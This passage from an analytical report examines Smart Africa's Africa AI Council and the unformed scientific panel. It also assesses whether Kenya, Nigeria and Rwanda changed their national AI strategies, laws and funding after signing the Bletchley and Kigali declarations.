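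Members other than the companies also have interests. The Gates Foundation has a seat on the council and paid for work on the council's strategic plan. A minister might favour putting a regional data centre in their own country. Removing the companies would deprive the council of people who know what large computing projects cost and why they fail. Google, Microsoft, Orange and InstaDeep hold only four of the 15 seats, and governments can ignore the council's advice.

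A more practical safeguard would be to publish members' interests, require members to step aside from decisions that affect their employers, and release the council's advice so that others can check it. 35Nord's announcement of the members mentions no such rules. If Smart Africa has adopted them internally, it could easily publish them.

### What the council has done

The council's mandate is to give "strategic, actionable recommendations". According to We Are Tech Africa's *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*, the council's work includes defining common AI frameworks, encouraging partnerships between governments and companies, and speeding up infrastructure and training. News Ghana reported that the council would oversee the $60 billion fund, but the Declaration gives it no such role.

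There is little public evidence of recommendations from the council so far. After the Barcelona meeting, Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director of emerging technologies and AI, spoke of progress on coordinated policy, capacity-building and partnerships. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) mentions no document, decision or deadline. Qhala had been developing an AI governance toolkit, an index of countries' AI talent and a framework for a pan-African research centre since early 2025. The council could adopt these, though Qhala started them before the council had any members.

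The council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, a digital development non-profit, launched the AI Leaders Collective to support these groups. Policymakers, researchers, companies and other specialists will work in short "sprints", each on one question from a working group, and compare what has succeeded or failed elsewhere. The Collective can draw on the two organisations' six years of work together on a network for data policy.

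Their announcement did not give dates for the first sprints or explain how they would choose participants, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). Africapreneurs expects the results to be easier to track than broad declarations because each sprint starts from a specific question, but that will be true only if Smart Africa publishes the questions and answers. The investment group could ask, for example, who should manage the Africa AI Fund and how much each type of contributor should pay.

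### The missing scientific panel

The Kigali signatories also endorsed a scientific panel, which The Star described as "a brain trust for Africa's AI ecosystem". There is no public sign that it has members, a chair or a research programme. The signatories assigned nobody to appoint the panel or launch the fund, whereas Smart Africa was already building the council, with partners and donor money, when they endorsed it. This probably explains much of the difference in progress.

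Other advisory bodies have taken on related work. The AU's Peace and Security Council has a five-member advisory group on AI in governance, peace and security, with one member from each AU region, according to the Institute for Security Studies. A newer Africa Public Interest AI Council, separate from Smart Africa's council, will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and the risks of AI to democracy, Njaaga reported in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*. Its remit is closer to the concerns of the civil-society groups that criticised the Kigali summit.

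The scientific panel still has a role alongside these bodies, because its task was to promote research and supply evidence to policymakers across the continent. It could begin with the shortage of African cases in databases of AI incidents, which Okolo pointed out in February 2026. A few researchers could start collecting incident reports in several countries well before the $60 billion is raised.

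## Whether national AI policies changed after governments signed

A declaration is most likely to influence national AI strategies, because they take few resources to write. Only one of the Bletchley Declaration's three African signatories had a national AI policy when the summit opened in November 2023, and all three have one now. The declaration may not have caused this change, since all three governments had begun work on AI policy before the summit, and several governments that did not attend have also adopted strategies.

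### Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda before and after the summit

Rwanda adopted its AI policy in April 2023, so signing the Bletchley Declaration that November cannot have caused it. Condia reported that the policy has six focus areas, including AI literacy, infrastructure and data, and came with a five-year budget. The main change since then is a new National AI Agency. Rwanda's cabinet had approved it by July 2026, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), which compared nine African countries.

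Kenya had no AI strategy in 2023 but had been moving towards one before the Bletchley summit. A government taskforce reported on blockchain and AI in 2019, and the country's digital master plan for 2022–2032 called for a national AI strategy that would cover safety, among other subjects, according to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). Kenya's standards bureau released a draft code of practice for AI in April 2024. The government unveiled the strategy on 27 March 2025, according to EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), almost 17 months after the summit.

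Nigeria also started early, setting up a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) in November 2020. Legislators began introducing AI bills in 2021, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. The digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, announced plans for a strategy in August 2023, continuing work his predecessor had begun, as Condia noted.

The completion date of Nigeria's strategy is less clear. The ministry held a four-day drafting workshop in April 2024 and produced a draft that August. *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (Ozibo, 2025) reported a launch in Lagos in April 2025. The ministry published the final text on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*. Yet in March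 2026, Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) described it as ready for rollout, with final approval still expected from the National Assembly. Measured from Bletchley, Nigeria took nine months to produce a draft, almost two years to publish the final text, and longer to finish if completion requires the Assembly's approval.

| Country | Before the summit | After the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data protection law and AI taskforce report, 2019; master plan calling for an AI strategy, 2022 | Draft code of practice, April 2024; strategy, March 2025; AI bill, February 2026; draft AI policy, 2026 |
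| Nigeria | NCAIR, 2020; AI bills from 2021; data protection law, June 2023; plans for a strategy, August 2023; AI research grants, October 2023 | Draft strategy, August 2024; advisory National AI Trust, February 2025; final strategy, September 2025; further AI bills, 2024–2025 |
| Rwanda | AI policy with a budget of about $76.5 million, April 2023 | Cabinet approval of a National AI Agency, by July 2026 |

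Signing may still have made Kenya and Nigeria finish their policies sooner, but the published dates alone are not enough to tell. A timetable from before the signing with a later finishing date would be good evidence that it did, as would a cabinet paper that gave the declaration as a reason for hurrying.

### Countries that were not at Bletchley

Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius, Senegal and South Africa did not join the Bletchley Declaration, so they offer a rough comparison with the African countries that did. Mauritius drafted Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, and Egypt's first dates from 2021. Senegal had a strategy by July 2024, when the African Union adopted its continental one, but it is unclear whether Senegal's came before or after the declaration. Buza and Taha list a Ghanaian strategy for 2025–2035 among those adopted by July 2026. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy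 after it emerged that some of its cited sources did not exist.

| Country | Joined Bletchley | First national AI strategy or policy | In place by November 2023 | In place in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Yes | April 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | March 2025 | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | September 2025 | No | Yes |
| Mauritius | No | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | No | 2021 | Yes | Yes |
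| Senegal | No | By July 2024 | Unclear | Yes |
| Ghana | No | By July 2026 | No | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Withdrawn | No | No |

The share of signatories with a strategy or policy rose by 67 percentage points, from one of the three to all three. Among the other five countries, it rose by 20 to 40 points, from two or three countries (depending on how Senegal is counted) to four. The signatories' increase was therefore 27 to 47 points larger.

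That difference depends heavily on South Africa. If its government had adopted a policy with sound references, the gap would shrink to between 7 and 27 points. Leaving Senegal aside, four of the countries in the table had no strategy at the time of the summit, and three of them (Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana) have since adopted one. This pattern is no evidence that signing helped, because even if the outcome were random, there was a 50% chance that the country still without a strategy would be one of the two non-signatories. The chance rises to 60% if Senegal is counted among the countries that started without a strategy.

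Even a clearer pattern would be hard to attribute to signing, because all three signatories already ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI in 2023. It would be better to compare them with the other seven governments in that top ten, using the date each began drafting its AI policy rather than the date it published it.

The comparison group has also changed since 2023. Senegal and South Africa, both in that group, joined the Paris statement in February 2025, so the table gives a clean comparison for Bletchley only until then. Neither Kenya nor Nigeria had published a final strategy by that date. The table can't be used to measure the Africa Declaration's effect, because all eight countries are on that declaration's list.

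Many African governments that did not sign the Bletchley Declaration have also adopted AI strategies. Kenya was the 16th African country with a national AI strategy, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, a commentary by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. At most three of those 16 had joined the declaration, so at least 13 had adopted a strategy without joining. In Buza and Taha's nine countries, all three signatories had adopted a strategy or policy by July 2026, as had four of the six others (Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana and Morocco).

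### Traces of Bletchley in the national texts

The dates of the national policies cannot show whether signing a declaration changed them, so their wording is better evidence. Rwanda's policy came before the Bletchley Declaration and could not cite it, but the Kenyan and Nigerian documents both mention it.

The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, in the August 2024 draft from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, lists signing the Bletchley Declaration among the steps the government had already taken on AI. It describes Nigeria as "committing to AI development that mitigates risk", but that passage doesn't link the signing to any measure. The next sentence is about a US-led agreement on secure AI. Buza and Taha found that the final strategy also refers to Bletchley, as well as to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the US government's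 framework for managing AI risks.

The Nigerian drafters gave much more space to advice on how to write a strategy. They recommended templates from the World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group, and they expected four recommendations in a Google report to guide the strategy. The first was for countries to adopt "cloud-first" policies, which would benefit Google because it sells cloud computing. On this evidence, consultants and companies influenced the document's structure more than the Bletchley signatories did.

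Kenya's AI strategy mentions the Bletchley Declaration twice, both times as part of the global context. The first passage cites it as an example of international collaboration, and the second says it advocates identifying AI risks to "inform risk-based policy development". Neither mentions that Kenya had joined the declaration. If signing had been an important reason for writing the strategy, these passages would have been an obvious place to say so.

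Kenya's strategy does, however, contain the strongest sign of the summit's influence in either country: a plan, among its governance projects, to "develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The strategy elsewhere credits the British summit with advancing the establishment of AI safety institutes, so the plan was evidently written with knowledge of where the idea came from. There is also a personal connection through Nusu Mwamanzi of the ICT ministry, who was secretary of the strategy's steering committee and is Kenya's nominee on the panel advising the International AI Safety Report.

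But what followed the summit may have influenced the plan more than the declaration did. Kenya had joined the international network of institutes four months before it unveiled the strategy, and membership gave it a practical reason to want its own institute. Nigeria's nominee on the same panel, Olubunmi Ajala, also played a leading part in his country's strategy, so a country did not need to join the network to have the same official in both roles.

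Frontier AI gets less attention than the institute might suggest. In its introduction, Kenya's strategy singles out automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance as misuses of AI. Nigeria's strategy lists job displacement, bias and privacy among the top ethical and social concerns. Cyberattacks overlap with the Bletchley agenda, but the rest are closer to the harms from everyday use of AI that critics of the summit wanted governments to address. Some people interviewed for Kenya's strategy asked the government to define AI safety in the context of the Global South, which suggests they found the summit's definition inadequate.

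The Kenyan strategy also calls for local safety standards, which the government would apply through safety audits and "conformity assessment schemes". These would be a form of safety testing if the government made them compulsory. The wording is not clear evidence of Bletchley's influence, because conformity assessment is a standard term in product regulation and the strategy uses it when explaining the EU's AI Act.

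### Strategies since the Kigali summit

Kenya unveiled its strategy eight days before governments signed the Africa Declaration, so the strategy could not have been based on the signed text. Nigeria published its final strategy more than five months after the Kigali summit, so officials had time to add something from the declaration. But dozens of entries in the bibliography of NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) list the same access date, 13 June 2024, so officials had probably done much of the research by then. Buza and Taha name Bletchley, but not the Africa Declaration, among the international texts the final strategy cites.

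National strategies may have influenced the Africa Declaration. The contributors to Nigeria's strategy include Shikoh Gitau of Qhala and Joris Cyizere of the Rwandan Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and both organisations helped coordinate the declaration. Qhala also helped convene the public meetings for Kenya's strategy.

Buza and Taha list the Africa Declaration among Nigeria's regional commitments, but they do not connect it to any of the policies they describe, including Ghana's strategy and Morocco's "AI 2030" roadmap. They give an overview of the policies and do not check them for wording borrowed from the declaration, so this omission is only weak evidence that the declaration had no influence.

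In July 2026, six francophone West African countries adopted a shared framework for governing AI. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Niyel, an advocacy organisation, led the initiative and announced it on 6 July alongside the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. The framework fits the Africa Declaration's aim of closer cooperation on regulation. Every francophone state in West Africa had signed that declaration, but none had joined the Bletchley Declaration.

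The West African framework has more direct explanations than the Africa Declaration. An advocacy organisation coordinated the work, and the region was already discussing AI governance. Buza and Taha reported that in January 2026 a meeting convened by the regional bloc ECOWAS had resolved to develop an AI governance framework for West Africa. If a draft cited the Kigali commitments, there would be stronger evidence that the declaration influenced the framework. The framework would almost certainly need national laws or regulations before it could bind companies in any of the six countries.

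### Other influences on national policy

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has influenced the Kenyan and Nigerian documents more clearly than either declaration has. Its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and the agency then developed a readiness assessment to help governments apply it. The assessment combines statistics with qualitative evidence on five subjects: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure.

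In Kenya, the assessors found that the constitution and the data protection law provided a foundation, but that the country needed rules specific to AI. They also reported too few women in the field, too few AI courses and barriers to sharing data. The Government of Kenya listed these findings in a table in its strategy and planned a review of existing laws, AI training in schools and universities, and rules for data sharing. Many experts would have recommended the same measures, so the match does not prove that the government planned them because of UNESCO. But the drafters used the assessment as evidence and mentioned Bletchley only as background. Nigeria's drafters also described UNESCO's method as a way to prepare a strategy, and UNESCO staff contributed to the final version of Nigeria's strategy.

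UNESCO's Recommendation is non-binding, so its influence is a point in favour of soft law. Unlike the summit declarations, however, it was followed by a method for assessing countries and a diagnosis of each one that officials could use when drafting policy.

African governments were also interested in AI policy well before Bletchley. In a UNESCO survey published in 2021, 13 of 32 African governments reported that they had launched an AI strategy. Some of the 13 probably counted drafts or broader digital plans, since three years later the AU could name only six countries with stand-alone strategies.

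Kenya's AI strategy describes the African Union's continental strategy at length and calls it a model that member states could readily adopt. The AU strategy recommends technical standards and bodies to certify AI systems, so it could explain Kenya's planned safety audits as well as the Bletchley Declaration could. It is a weaker explanation for Nigeria's strategy, because the drafting workshop took place three months before the AU adopted its text. It cannot explain why Rwanda, Egypt and Mauritius acted when they did.

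Kenya's AI strategy was partly a foreign-aid project. The strategy acknowledges support from the German development ministry, the EU, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, carried out the project. The working group included four people from GIZ, the German development agency, and three from Kenya's ICT ministry, but ministry officials held seven of the eight seats on the steering committee.

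The acknowledgements do not tie any of the project's funding to a declaration. Britain's foreign ministry may have helped Kenya because Kenya had signed the declaration at Bletchley, where Britain hosted the summit, but Germany and Canada supported the same project without having hosted it.

Kenya's and Nigeria's data protection laws both cover decisions made by automated systems. Kenya's AI bill builds partly on its data protection law. Nyarangi (2026) reported in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* that the bill is meant to fill gaps in that law and in the country's science and technology law.

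The bill also looks similar to EU law. Buza and Taha's summary includes human oversight, transparency, record-keeping, and safeguards for robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, all of which the EU requires for high-risk AI systems. A bill in Morocco would ban systems that pose "unacceptable" risks, the top risk category in the EU's law. The EU's example can therefore explain similar proposals both in a country that joined the Bletchley Declaration and in Morocco, which did not.

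Chatbots may be the simplest explanation for the increase in AI policies after the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Digital Policy Alert, the project behind Buza and Taha's comparison, recorded 257 regulatory developments on AI worldwide from January 2020 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or about seven a month. It recorded 3,305 between then and July 2026, or about 75 a month. The summit took place a year into this surge, so policies would probably have multiplied even without it.

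### Money, laws and enforcement

A published strategy shows that a government has a plan, but not that the finance ministry has funded it or that a regulator can enforce it.

Rwanda's policy had the clearest budget, about $15 million a year, but the government set it before Bletchley, and a budget does not show how much was spent. Kenya's strategy calls for three AI-capable data centres and a national chip factory within five years, which are firmer targets than any in the declarations. Its project tables list outcomes and performance indicators but not costs. The strategy proposes a national fund for AI and emerging technology, drawing on the government's research budget. People interviewed for the strategy had warned that Kenya's AI efforts were often underfunded.

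According to Balogun in BusinessDay, the *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* study found Nigeria strong on carrying out its strategy but short of committed financing. Officials gave a more positive account in NCAIR's *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026), listing six Nigerian language models and ₦12 billion for digital-economy research clusters, or about $9 million at the exchange rate in the 2024 draft strategy.

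The grants for 45 researchers and start-ups on that list cannot be a result of the strategy, because the government launched them before both the Bletchley summit and the drafting workshop. Some promised institutions are also missing. The 2024 draft proposed an expert group on AI ethics, but Buza and Taha still described it as a plan two years later.

None of the nine countries in the comparison had a comprehensive AI law by July 2026. Kenya and Nigeria both have bills before parliament. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), a bill sponsored by nominated senator Karen Nyamu to regulate AI and create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner had its first reading on 2 April 2026. The bill includes testing requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 No 4*. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*,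 a page on the Kenyan legislation tracker Mzalendo, lists it as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote.

In its strategy, the government planned to begin with soft regulation and write an AI law "as AI matures in Kenya", but Nyamu's bill came out only eleven months later. Two weeks before the bill, Kenya's High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. Such domestic pressure is a more immediate reason to legislate than a declaration from 2023.

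Nigeria's data protection and financial regulators already impose some binding requirements to test AI. A data protection directive that took effect in September 2025 requires organisations that use AI to process personal data to try out their tools in low-risk settings first, monitor them afterwards, and stop using any whose risks they cannot reduce enough. The central bank's June 2025 standards for anti-money-laundering systems require annual independent checks of AI models for accuracy, fairness and bias. Neither rule is designed to test whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control.

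Regulators can also act under existing law alone. A few months before Bletchley, Kenya's government stopped Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, from signing up new users while it investigated privacy and security concerns. At the time, Kenya had a data protection law but no AI strategy, and had not yet signed any of the AI declarations.
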